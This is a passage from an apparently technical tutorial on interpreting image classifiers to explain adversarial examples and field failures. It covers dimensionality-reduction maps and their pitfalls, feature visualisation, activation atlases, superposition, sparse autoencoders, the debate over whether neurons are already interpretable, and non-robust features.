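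| Method | One gradient step | Ten gradient steps | Smallest successful change |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMAP | 86.2% | 99.5% | 34.7% |
| t-SNE | 85.5% | 99.5% | 21.4% |
| PCA | 29.0% | 40.6% | 19.7% |
| UMAP fitted to clean images only | 15.9% | 13.8% | 12.0% |

PCA did badly because two straight directions can rarely keep ten classes apart. The last row is more surprising. UMAP scored 99.5% under the ten-step attack when it placed clean and attacked images together, but only 13.8% when it added the attacked images to a finished map of clean ones. A neural network trained to imitate UMAP scored 97.7% when it added the attacked images to a finished map. An investigator who needs to add images later should therefore test the map first.

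A low score can occur even when the map is accurate, because an attack that makes the smallest successful change probably leaves the activations just past the boundary between two classes. The nearest clean image there may still belong to the true class, even in all 512 dimensions. Computing the score in the full layer would give a fair standard for judging each map. High scores have a weakness too, because the score counts an attacked image near the edge of a class the same as one at its centre, and t-SNE often makes the two look alike.

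### How the algorithms create and hide gaps

Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, found this problem in a t-SNE map of CIFAR-10 activations. Images for which the classifier's probabilities were spread over several classes appeared inside well-separated clusters.

To study the cause, they generated 500 points from two overlapping groups, made a t-SNE map and froze it. They then added one point and moved it gradually from the centre of one group to the centre of the other. At some point, its best position on the map jumped from one cluster to the other instead of passing smoothly between them. The original data had only two dimensions, so an ordinary scatter plot would have shown the overlap exactly. A low perplexity setting also broke the groups into many small fragments that weren't in the data.

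Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that the strength of a clustering can't be inferred from a t-SNE map. The main reason is that adding the same constant C to every squared distance leaves the map unchanged. In the formula for p(j|i), adding C multiplies every exponential by the same factor, exp(−C / 2σᵢ²), which cancels between the numerator and the denominator.

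Suppose images in the same cluster are 1 unit apart and images in different clusters are 10 units apart. Adding 10,000 to the squared distances, 1 and 100, changes the distances to about 100.0 and 100.5. The clusters are now barely distinguishable, but t-SNE has exactly the same set of possible maps for both datasets. The silhouette score, (b − a) / max(a, b), falls from 0.9 to about 0.005, where a is the average distance from a point to the rest of its own cluster and b is the average distance to the nearest other cluster.

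This can matter in practice, because independent noise in hundreds of dimensions adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance. The same property can help an investigator who wants to ignore such noise, but it also means that the width of a gap on the map doesn't indicate its width in the layer. Bergam and colleagues built an impostor dataset of this kind from genetic measurements of 2,638 cells, and its t-SNE map was essentially indistinguishable from the original's. In a preliminary test, UMAP also drew similar clusters for both datasets, though it arranged them differently.

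t-SNE also represents outliers poorly, which is a serious problem for anyone investigating field failures. The probabilities from each image must add up to one, so even an isolated image gets neighbours, and the algorithm pulls its dot towards them. Bergam and colleagues measured isolation as the gap between one point and the rest, divided by the width of the rest or by one, whichever is larger. They proved that no finished t-SNE map of a large dataset can show a value much above 3.3, however extreme the original, and in practice they seldom saw more than 0.2. In a set of 5,050 financial transactions, PCA kept most of the 50 fraudulent ones apart, whereas t-SNE mixed them with the ordinary ones. In the same way, a field photograph unlike anything in the training data could end up in the middle of a familiar class. PCA or the Mahalanobis distance is better for finding it.

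A single point can also hide real clusters. Bergam and colleagues generated 400 points in 2,000 dimensions, forming two groups that t-SNE separated correctly. Adding one point at the average of all the points removed the separation on the map, because that point became the nearest neighbour of most of the others. UMAP was less sensitive to one such point, but several could still change the shape of its clusters.

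UMAP can also place similar images far apart. *EmbedOR* (2025) reports that UMAP drew handwritten 1s far from 4s and 7s, although many of these digits are easy to confuse. UMAP's results also vary between runs. In *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025), two UMAP maps of the same data with the same default settings were arranged differently, and only one showed part of one class inside another. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) describes a t-SNE setting called exaggeration, which strengthens the attraction between neighbours. A low value gives more separate clusters and a high value draws more connections between them, so the user's choice partly determines whether two classes appear to touch.

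### Variance and importance

PCA has a different weakness, which is that the directions with the most variance may be irrelevant to the decision. Suppose a layer has two independent directions with variances of 100 and 1, and the classifier's output depends only on the second, with "healthy" above zero and "diseased" below. The first principal component accounts for about 99% of the variance but contains no information about the output. If an attack moves an image's activations from (12, 0.5) to (12, −0.5), the output changes but the position on the first component stays at 12.

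With only two directions, a two-dimensional map would still include the second one. A third direction with a variance of 50 would take its place, and the map would then show 150/151 of the variance, or 99.3%, but still nothing about the decision. t-SNE and UMAP can have the same problem, because the distances they start from also come mostly from the high-variance directions.

Trained networks do develop such imbalances. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024), a small network was trained to output two unrelated features of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The network learned to output both perfectly on new data. In its last hidden layer, however, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the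 hard one for only about 5%, according to *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on the same experiments.

A map of the first two components showed two clean clusters for the easy feature and no trace of the hard one. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only those two components, the network still had perfect accuracy on the easy feature, but its accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance until they kept at least four. A t-SNE map did somewhat better, but it also failed to show the hard feature when the network had to output enough easy ones.

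They also checked that the network used both directions. Shifting the activations along either feature's direction reversed the answer for that feature and left the other answer unchanged, except under extremely large shifts. The hard feature needed a smaller shift. In a network like this, an attack could change an answer with a shift too small to notice on a map.

Low variance doesn't always mean that a feature is complex. Lampinen and colleagues found that features also took up less variance when the network learned them later, or when they were present in 10% of the training examples instead of 50%. The bias towards simple features can also reverse. In one set of image experiments, an object's shape took up more variance than its colour in networks with shortcut connections between layers, although colour was easier to learn.

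The investigator can choose an axis from the classifier's weights to show movement that matters to the decision. In the last hidden layer, the difference between two classes' weight vectors is the direction that separates their scores. For the three-neuron example, subtracting the weights for "8" from those for "3" gives (1, −4, 0.5). The original activations score 0.8 along this direction and the altered ones score −0.4, so the score crosses zero as the answer changes from "3" to "8". Plotting this score against the first principal component shows the decision and the largest variation together. *DeepView* (2019) similarly takes the classifier's decisions into account when placing the dots across a whole map. Such a map shows how the network divides the images, but its clusters aren't independent evidence that the activations are well separated.

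### Checking a map

The easiest check is to redraw a t-SNE or UMAP map with five or ten random seeds and several perplexities or neighbour counts, which will show which clusters depend on the settings. Liu and colleagues recommend measuring how sensitive each dot is to a tiny change in its input, and repeating this at different perplexities. When a low perplexity fragments the map, more dots are highly sensitive, so they advise against perplexities below the point where the curve of sensitivity against perplexity levels off. They also change each input by a moderate amount and record how far its dot moves, which helps to identify ambiguous images whose placement looks more certain than it is. t-SNE may rearrange whole clusters after a small change in the data, so a cluster that moves across the page from one layer's map to the next hasn't necessarily moved in activation space.

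The second check is neighbour preservation. For each image, the investigator finds its 15 nearest neighbours in the full layer and counts how many are still among the 15 nearest dots on the map. If nine remain, that image scores 0.6. The investigator should check the scores of the failing images separately, since a good average can hide a few badly placed dots. Rauber and colleagues give similar advice and add that patterns in a high-quality part of a map can be relied on. That claim is too strong for the gaps between clusters. The impostor datasets keep the same order of neighbours as the originals, so a map could score perfectly on this check and still exaggerate those gaps.

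If the explanation depends on a gap in the map, the investigator therefore has to confirm that the gap exists in the original space. For two clusters, the investigator can use the full activation vectors to compare the average distance within each cluster with the average distance between them, or to calculate the silhouette score. If an attacked image appears to have joined another class, its nearest clean neighbours in the full layer should also belong to that class.

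*HOLE* (Athreya and Rosen, 2025) does this for many clusters at once. It uses persistent homology, a branch of topology, to track how images group together as a distance threshold rises. Each image starts on its own, and the method links any two images closer than the threshold and records when groups merge. Groups that last over a wide range of thresholds are well separated. The method finds the clusters in the full activation vectors and uses PCA only to lay out the picture. Athreya and Rosen acknowledge that the merging is equivalent to single-linkage clustering, an older method in which a short chain of ambiguous images can join two otherwise distinct classes.

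They applied it to 200 CIFAR-10 images in an image classifier with 96% accuracy. Homogeneity, the share of images in the largest cluster of their own class, stayed near 0.05 through the early and middle layers, then rose to 0.77 at layer 10 and 0.87 at layer 11. The change may be less abrupt than it looks, because the method selects the threshold with the highest quality score, which is 0.7 times purity (the share of images that belong to their cluster's majority class) plus 0.3 times homogeneity. Leaving all 200 images separate gives a purity of 1 and a homogeneity of 0.05, which scores 0.715. Clusters with 0.7 on both measures would score only 0.7, so the method would select the 200 separate images and show almost no class structure. Plotting purity and homogeneity at every threshold would reveal any partial clusters in the earlier layers.

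## Finding what neurons and directions respond to

A map shows which images have similar activations, but not which property they share. To explain a failure, an investigator has to find out what the changed neurons or directions respond to. An attack or a new setting can change hundreds of activations, so it helps to start with the ones that contributed most to the wrong answer. In the last hidden layer, a neuron's contribution is the change in its activation multiplied by the difference between its weights for the two classes. In the three-neuron example, the second activation rose by 0.3, and its weight for "3" minus its weight for "8" is −4. This changed the score difference by −1.2, which accounts for the entire fall from 0.8 to −0.4. In earlier layers, the gradient of the score difference replaces the difference in weights, and the result is approximate because the later layers aren't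 linear.

### Dataset examples

The easiest way to interpret a neuron is to run the network on a large set of images and look at the ones that activate it most. In a convolutional layer, the investigator also notes where in each image the activation peaked and crops the image to the area that could have affected that peak. The same method works for a direction v, except that the investigator ranks the images by v·h(x).

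Neurons are usually a better place to start than arbitrary directions. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) reports that random directions often seem interpretable, but at a lower rate than single neurons. Szegedy and colleagues, however, found random directions just as meaningful.

The choice of images limits what this method can find. Suppose a neuron responds to brown patches, whether they are diseased spots or bare soil. If every laboratory leaf lies on a plain background, the top laboratory images will all show diseased leaves, and the investigator will label the neuron a disease detector. Searching the field images as well would show that the neuron also responds to soil.

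The images that activate a neuron most strongly can also mislead when the failure involves weaker activations. If a neuron's activation is around 8 on its top 20 images, and an attack raises its activation on another image from 0.1 to 0.4, those 20 images reveal little about the change. The investigator should also look at a random sample of images with activations between 0.1 and 0.4. These are often harder to describe, and if they have nothing visible in common, the label taken from the top images doesn't explain the attack.

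### Feature visualisation

Real images contain many things at once, so a property may appear in all the top examples without affecting the neuron. Feature visualisation tries to separate the two by synthesising an image that activates the neuron strongly. It uses gradient ascent on the input:

1. Start with an image of random noise.
2. Compute the gradient of the neuron's activation with respect to the pixels.
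3. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the activation.
4. Repeat until the activation stops rising.

Projected gradient descent works in nearly the same way, except that an attacker raises the loss instead of a neuron's activation and has to keep the input close to a real image. The target can also be a whole channel, a direction in activation space or a class.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert got better pictures of a class by maximising its logit than by maximising its probability. Suppose there are only two classes and both have logits of 3, so each has a probability of 50%. Lowering the second logit to 0 raises the probability of the first class to 95%, although the evidence for it hasn't changed. An image made by maximising the probability may therefore show evidence against the other classes and contain nothing typical of the class itself.

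Optimizing an image to activate a neuron, with no further constraint, usually produces noise and fine repeating patterns that activate the neuron strongly but mean nothing to a person. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert think these patterns are closely related to adversarial examples. They don't fully understand the cause, but suspect layers that skip or pool positions, which leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

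Researchers get legible pictures by adding regularisers, which are constraints that favour more natural images. A typical objective is

maximise E[a(T(x))] − λR(x)

Here a is the activation, T is a random change such as a small shift, rotation or rescaling, and E is the average over those changes. R measures roughness, for instance by summing the differences between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets its weight. The random changes suppress patterns that raise the activation only at one exact position. The roughness penalty removes fine noise, but it also discourages real edges. A third kind of constraint restricts the search to images that a separately trained generator can produce. The images then look like photographs, but it is hard to know which details come from the neuron and which from the generator.

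Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert also change the coordinates the search uses. They represent the image by its spatial frequencies, scaled to have equal energy, and by uncorrelated colour channels. This doesn't change which image is the best possible one, but it makes the search much more likely to end at a legible image.

Regularisation can mislead someone investigating an attack, because the fine patterns it removes may be the ones the attack added to the image. For example, a regularised picture could show fur when the attack activated the neuron with a faint texture that looks nothing like fur. The investigator should therefore also keep the unregularised picture and check whether the neuron responds when the attack's perturbation is added to other images.

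A single optimised image may also show only one of the things that activate a neuron. In one case, the image contained two eyes and downward curves, which suggested a detector for the tops of dogs' heads. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then generated several images together, adding a term to the objective that rewards differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes and one had upward curves, so fur texture became the better explanation. The dataset examples, which included a spoon with a colour and texture like dog fur, broadly supported this. However, rewarding differences can introduce details unrelated to the neuron.

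Erhan and colleagues introduced the basic idea of this method in 2009, and most of the well-known improvements up to 2017 were new regularisers. *VITAL* (2025), by Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, is a recent successor that guides the search with the statistics of activations from real images and a measure of which activations are relevant to the target. Its pictures have fewer repeated patterns and artefacts, and Görgün and colleagues report that they are easier for people to understand. Bringing the picture closer to real images has the same drawback as using a generator, because some of what the picture shows may come from those images.

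### How far to trust the pictures

A picture can be clear and still misrepresent how a neuron behaves on photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Trust Your Eyes*, demonstrated this by building circuits that deceive the method. In simplified form, such a circuit computes

f(x) = (1 − g(x)) · a(x) + g(x) · b(x)

where a is an ordinary neuron and b responds to a picture chosen by the researcher. The gate g is a small classifier that outputs 0 for natural images and 1 for the kind of image that appears during feature visualisation. On photographs, the unit behaves like a. Gradient ascent begins with noise, where the gate is open to b, and ends with the researcher's picture. Someone who relied on that picture would be wrong about every photograph.

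Nobody expects training to produce this exact circuit, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined ordinary networks. They compared the activations for synthetic and natural images layer by layer. The activations were very different through much of the network, even when the synthetic image was made for the same class as the natural ones. An image can therefore reach a high score through different intermediate activations than photographs do. The same comparison can be used to check a neuron's visualisation. If the visualisation and the photographs that activate the neuron most produce very different activations in earlier layers, the visualisation is weak evidence about how the neuron responds to photographs.

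They also proved a theorem that limits what anyone could learn from such pictures. Even if the search always finds the true optimum and the user can read it perfectly, the user can't reliably predict the unit's activation on other inputs without already knowing that the unit computes one of a very restricted set of functions, which doesn't include general neural networks.

For example, suppose two neurons both reach their maximum activation of 10 on the same synthetic image, but in photographs one responds to dogs and the other to cars. Their visualisations would be identical. Knowing how fast an activation can change helps predict the response only to photographs close to the synthetic image. If the activation can fall by at most 1 per unit of distance, it must be at least 8 on a photograph 2 units away, but on a photograph 50 units away the lower bound is −40, which rules out nothing.

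The theorem concerns what is guaranteed for every function in a class. Trained networks are far from arbitrary, and a picture can suggest a good hypothesis about one. In *How Well Do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether such pictures help people in practice. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and had to choose which square changed a neuron's activation more. They were right 60% of the time with no information about the neuron, 68% with synthetic images that activated it strongly, and 66% to 67% with alternatives such as natural images from the dataset.

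The uncertainty on these figures is 3 or 4 percentage points, so the experiment found no real advantage for synthetic images. Both kinds of image helped a little. Since natural examples take almost no effort to obtain, an investigator should begin with them and then use feature visualisation to check the first label that comes to mind, as with the dog fur.

### Activation atlases and the noodle test

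Inspecting one neuron at a time is slow, and it misses combinations of neurons that occur together. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, combined feature visualisation with the two-dimensional maps of the previous section. They worked with InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. An atlas takes four steps:

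1. Run a million images through the network and record the activation vector at one random position in each.
2. Arrange the million vectors in two dimensions with UMAP or t-SNE.
3. Lay a grid over the map and average the activation vectors in each cell.
4. For each cell, synthesise an image whose activations point in the direction of that average.

For the last step, maximising the dot product h·v alone can favour an image whose activations are large but don't point along v. Carter and colleagues multiply the dot product by a power of the cosine similarity, which gives (h·v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ. Suppose v is (1, 0) and two candidate images have activations of (10, 10) and (8, 0). The dot products are 10 and 8, so the first image scores higher. With n = 1, the scores become about 7.1 and 8, and the second image scores higher because its activations point exactly along v.

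Each cell also has a label for the class it supports most. Multiplying an activation vector by the gradient of a class's logit estimates how much those activations raise that logit, and the label is the class with the highest average estimate over the cell. In the middle of the network, an atlas shows regions of animal heads, fur, water, text and fruit. Closer to the output, the pictures correspond more directly to classes.

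If UMAP puts unrelated activations in the same cell of an atlas, their average may not correspond to any real image, and the synthesised picture will be a blend. The choice of grid size can hide a feature in the same way. An atlas also covers only the kinds of image used to build it, so anyone investigating a field failure would need to include field images.

Carter and colleagues adapted one of these pictures to compare two classes, "frying pan" and "wok", placing activations further to one side the more they favoured that class. Some differences were expected, such as the wok's rounder, deeper shape. The wok side also had an icon that looked like noodles, and its activations strongly supported the class "carbonara". Carter and colleagues suspected that the training photographs showed noodles in woks more often than in frying pans.

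If that was right, adding noodles to a photograph of a frying pan should make the network more likely to answer "wok". The researchers pasted a small picture of noodles into the corner of such photographs. This fooled the network 45% of the time, according to OpenAI, where some of them worked. The pan was still in the photograph, so a person would have called it a frying pan.

A pasted patch might change the network's answer only because it covers part of the pan, so Carter and colleagues compared their patches with patches of random noise that covered the same area. Only changes beyond those caused by noise are evidence about the noodles. They tested ten patches for various pairs of classes, each on 1,000 images. On average, the network's answer changed to the intended class for about two images in five. This rose to about one in two when they chose the best corner and size for each image,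 partly because this allowed several attempts per image.

Other patches seemed to work because the network responded to two unrelated objects in similar ways. When comparing "grey whale" with "great white shark", the atlas showed something that looked like both a baseball's red stitching and a shark's teeth and pink mouth. Adding a small baseball to a photograph of a grey whale changed the network's answer to "great white shark", and a larger one changed it to "baseball". The network also seemed to recognise a diver's air tank with activations it used for steam locomotives. OpenAI reports that some patches of this kind worked up to 93% of the time.

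These two cases would need different fixes. Noodles are a shortcut because they predict "wok" in the training photographs but don't make a pan a wok. Adding photographs of noodles in frying pans could weaken that link. In the baseball case, the network uses the same activations for two things that look alike, and more photographs of whales might not change that.

The test is good evidence that noodles can change the network's answer, but weaker evidence about why it gets unaltered photographs wrong, because Carter and colleagues chose promising comparisons, used one network and took the photographs from its training set. An investigator could check whether the network misclassifies unaltered photographs of frying pans more often when they contain noodles. If it doesn't, noodles are a weakness of the network but not the cause of its errors on unaltered photographs.

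### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found one in InceptionV1, unit 55 in the layer mixed4e, that responded to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies. If such a neuron's activation rises during an attack, its dataset examples can't show whether the network detected more cat features or more car features.

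The usual explanation became superposition, which *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) helped to popularise. A layer with 512 neurons has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other, but a network may benefit from representing thousands of features. It can do this if their directions overlap slightly. Two random directions in 512 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.04, so the layer can fit a very large number of directions that are nearly at right angles.

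Superposition works well only if few features are active at once. If every active feature has a strength of 1, five active features typically cause a total false reading of about 0.1 in another feature, which is small enough to ignore. With 500 active, the total is typically about 1, as large as the reading from a feature that is really active. Most features are absent from any given photograph, so researchers thought training could plausibly produce superposition.

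Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, although people often conflate the two. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists several ways to get one without the other. The simplest is a rotation. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents "cat" along (0.71, 0.71) and "car" along (0.71, −0.71). The first neuron responds equally to both, so it looks polysemantic. But the two directions are at right angles, so reading one feature isn't affected by the other. Investigating interference therefore requires measuring the overlap between directions, not just counting polysemantic neurons.

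### Sparse autoencoders

If features lie along directions that don't match the neurons, the investigator needs a way to find those directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns them from the activations of the first. It turns an activation vector h into a longer list of strengths f, then rebuilds h from that list:

f = ReLU(Wₑh + bₑ)

ĥ = W_d f + b_d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_d is a direction in the original activation space, so the rebuilt vector ĥ is a sum of those directions, multiplied by their strengths, plus a constant. Training minimises

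L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength, which encourages the autoencoder to reconstruct each activation vector from only a few directions. The directions usually have a fixed length of one, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the directions ten times longer and the strengths ten times smaller.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and the activation vector is (3, 4). The autoencoder could reconstruct it from the two neurons' own directions with strengths of 3 and 4, for a total of 7, or from the single direction (0.6, 0.8) with a strength of 5. Both reconstructions are exact, but the second has a lower penalty. If (0.6, 0.8) occurs often in the data, the autoencoder will tend to learn it as a separate direction.

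The penalty also makes the autoencoder consistently underestimate the feature's strength. With that one direction active, the loss is (5 − f)² + λf, which is lowest when f is 5 − λ/2. For λ = 1, the strength is 4.5 instead of 5. Some newer versions avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the largest strengths.

In 2023, researchers at Anthropic used the method to decompose a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 features. Some features responded to DNA sequences, others to legal language or Hebrew text. A person who scored both features and neurons without knowing which was which found the features much easier to interpret.

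To explain a failure, the investigator encodes the clean and the failing inputs, lists the strengths that changed most, and looks at dataset examples for each. This requires far more data and training than the earlier methods, because the autoencoder needs a large sample of activations and each layer needs its own autoencoder. It also adds a source of error, because an autoencoder trained on ordinary activations may not fully reconstruct those from an attacked input, and the part it misses could be what changed the answer.

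The investigator can check whether the autoencoder has kept the change that caused an error by putting the rebuilt vector ĥ back into the classifier in place of h. If the classifier now gives the right answer for an attacked image, the autoencoder has discarded that change, and its list of features can't explain the attack. The list also isn't definitive, because a larger dictionary may split one feature into several, and the choice of λ affects how many the autoencoder finds.

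### Are neurons already interpretable?

The case for sparse autoencoders rests largely on the belief that neurons are too mixed up to study directly. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that this belief is mostly mistaken. He co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks.

His best-known example is the cat-and-car neuron. Cammarata looked again at the images that activate it and concluded that they shared a V shape, found in a cat's pointed face and in the front of a car seen at an angle. The neuron also responds to V-shaped flames, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. He says InceptionV1 has over a hundred neurons that detect a pose or shape across different kinds of object.

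The pool table and the train support his reading, because neither is a cat or a car. But people can nearly always find some description that fits a grid of pictures, so predicting new cases is a stronger test. An investigator could collect round-faced cats, cars seen from the side, and other kinds of V-shaped objects, then check whether the activation depends on the shape or the object. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common. The disagreement is then partly about whether a shared contour makes two things related.

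Cammarata also disputes the evidence from *Zoom In* that a network had spread a car feature over unrelated dog neurons. He now says that no later neuron uses that combination, so the network wasn't storing the car there. He blames InceptionV1's design for the last layer looking hopelessly mixed. When he trained versions with later architectural improvements, keeping the size and the data the same, he judged 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easily interpretable. Across a 300-fold range of sizes, he found that smaller networks had broader neurons, such as one for all cars, and didn't combine unrelated things. Superposition would predict more mixing in smaller networks, so this is his most relevant evidence against it, although it depends on his own judgement of which neurons are interpretable.

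He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron acquires related uses during training. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then also "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last uses would call the neuron polysemantic.

For language models, Cammarata's estimates come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an openly available model. The audit treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate poles. About 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% weren't yet understood. He warns that the figures depend on how many weak activations are counted and on what qualifies as one job.

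In 2023, Cammarata's own project at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, points out that this figure isn't directly comparable with the new one. A fairer comparison uses the older model, GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons from that model. Because the model is the same, the increase must come from better tools, a looser standard or both.

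IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but thought the essay defined a single meaning too loosely. Several of its examples still looked polysemantic to him. He also doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete account of a neuron, because a neuron whose main function is known could still play a different role when it is active together with certain others. This matters for adversarial examples because an attacker searches for the unusual combinations that a description of ordinary behaviour leaves out.

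A technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed on 10 November. It studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which uses only some of its parts, called experts, for each piece of text. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the neurons in those experts to zero on every pass, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either one role or one that mattered far more than the rest, though the researchers accept that some are genuinely polysemantic.

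Tigges and colleagues also tested whether written descriptions of neurons could predict their activations, which is a better standard than whether a description sounds right. Given only the description, a second model could tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, but this is an easy comparison because random text seldom resembles those passages. In a harder test, they removed a neuron's activations and replaced the strong ones with values predicted from its description, which undid 73% of the recoverable damage. They also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

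The small number of active neurons may not be typical. In a short post on the forum LessWrong, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit of a 2.9% rise in loss to 23 models. Among the Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons that had to be kept fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew. But the total number of neurons rose about twentyfold, so explaining one prediction involves many more neurons in the largest model than in the smallest.

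In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a language model's output instead of what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron added "John" both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. That neuron looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but its effect is the same in both cases. A neuron could still pass this test while doing unrelated things on different occasions, so the result supports a narrower claim than Cammarata's.

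None of this work rules out interference as a cause of adversarial examples. A network could have neurons with clear main functions and still represent features along overlapping directions. The descriptions are also most accurate for strong activations, whereas an attack may work through many weak ones. Small shifts in these can add up, as the small pixel changes did in Goodfellow and colleagues' arithmetic. Removing weak activations may do little harm on ordinary inputs, as Tigges and colleagues found, but they could still cause harm when an attacker has pushed them all towards the wrong class. For an adversarial example, the investigator should therefore add up the contributions of all the neurons that changed, including the weak ones, before focusing on the few with the clearest descriptions.

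## Fragile features and interfering features as causes of adversarial examples

Knowing what the changed neurons respond to doesn't explain why a tiny change to the pixels can alter them so much. Two of the candidate causes might explain it: fragile features, which a tiny change to the input can reverse, and interference between features. Either explanation must fit what researchers see when they follow attacked images through a network.

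### The panda's missing ears

In *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018) attacked 1,000 photographs and examined how ResNet101, a 101-layer classifier, processed them. The network classified 96.3% of the originals correctly, but only 0.9% of the attacked versions. An expert on adversarial attacks then used the researchers' software to study 11 attacked photographs of pandas, all of which the network had labelled guenon monkeys.

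The software selects the channels that matter most to a prediction by combining activations with gradients, which estimate how much each channel affects the prediction. It doesn't rely on activations alone because the most active channels aren't always the most important. In a photograph of a sheepdog, for example, the most active channel detected a ball.

The activations of the clean and attacked pandas had a cosine similarity of almost 1 through the early layers, but it fell sharply at one later layer and eventually reached 0. Where it first fell, the channel that changed most was one that normally responds to black patches like a panda's ears, and it didn't respond to the attacked images. In the next layer the expert examined, a channel for panda faces had also stopped responding.

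This explains why the network no longer output "panda", but not why it output "monkey" instead. The expert compared an attacked image with ordinary photographs of guenons and found high activation in a channel for monkey faces, concentrated in the top right corner. That corner contained a dark strip with a bright strip on each side, which resembles the markings on a guenon's face.

The explanation is plausible, but the expert found the strip by searching the image for something that would fit. Checking the same corner of the clean photograph would show whether the attack created the false face or only strengthened an existing response. Liu and colleagues call the missing ears the root cause of the error. Testing that would require restoring the ear activations and seeing whether the network answered "panda" again.

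The attacked panda image also fooled VGG-16, an older network whose weights the attack hadn't used. VGG-16 classified it as a beagle, apparently because a channel for a beagle's black nose responded to the panda's black ear. ResNet101 had instead failed to detect the ear. An explanation of one network's error may therefore not apply to another network, even when the same image fools both.

### Attacks that imitate another image's activations

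Most attacks aim only to change the predicted class. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, instead made one photograph imitate the hidden activations of another. Let x be the photograph to alter, g the photograph to imitate (the guide), and h the activations of a chosen layer. The attack searches for an image x′ that solves

minimise ‖h(x′) − h(g)‖² subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

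Each pixel could usually change by at most 10 of 255 brightness steps, which was barely noticeable. In one test, for each of 100 random pairs of photographs, one photograph was altered so that its activations in the last hidden layer of a standard classifier matched those of the other, called the guide. The network never gave the altered photograph its original class, and in 95% of cases it gave the guide's class, although the formula used to alter the photographs doesn't include classes.

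In a larger test with over 20,000 pairs, 92% of the attacked images ended up further from their originals than two photographs of the original's class typically are from each other. The attacked images were close to their guides, as intended, and in 71 of 100 pairs the two had exactly the same three nearest neighbours. Sabour and colleagues also modelled how real photographs vary around each guide, and the attacked images fitted that pattern much as real neighbours did.

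This limits what a map of activations can reveal, because a dot's position shows how the network represents an image, which may differ from what the image contains. Suppose an attacked photograph of a car produces activations in one layer that resemble those of a dog photograph. Even a perfect map of that layer would place the car among the dogs. Its nearest neighbours in the full layer would also be dogs, and its Mahalanobis distance might be normal.

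An investigator can guard against this by displaying the photographs beside their dots and by mapping earlier layers too. Sabour and colleagues reconstructed images from the activations and found that those from higher layers looked less like the original photograph and more like the guide. An image is worth examining more closely if its neighbours are cars in an early layer and dogs in a late one.

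*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) describes the reverse case, in which an attacker changes an image almost beyond recognition but the network keeps its correct answer. On CIFAR-10, a second network's accuracy on such images fell to 48.5%, while the attacked network's stayed at 100%. A detector based on the Mahalanobis distance flagged all of these images, but Borji then adapted the attack to evade it, and the adapted attack succeeded just as often as the original.

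### Non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that attacks exploit patterns that really do predict the label. Ordinary training optimizes only for accuracy, so it does not favor an animal's ears over a faint texture that predicts the class equally well.

Their definitions apply to two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. A feature f is any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

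- A feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average: E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0.
- A useful feature is robust if it still agrees after the worst permitted change: E[min y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0, where the minimum covers every change δ within the budget.
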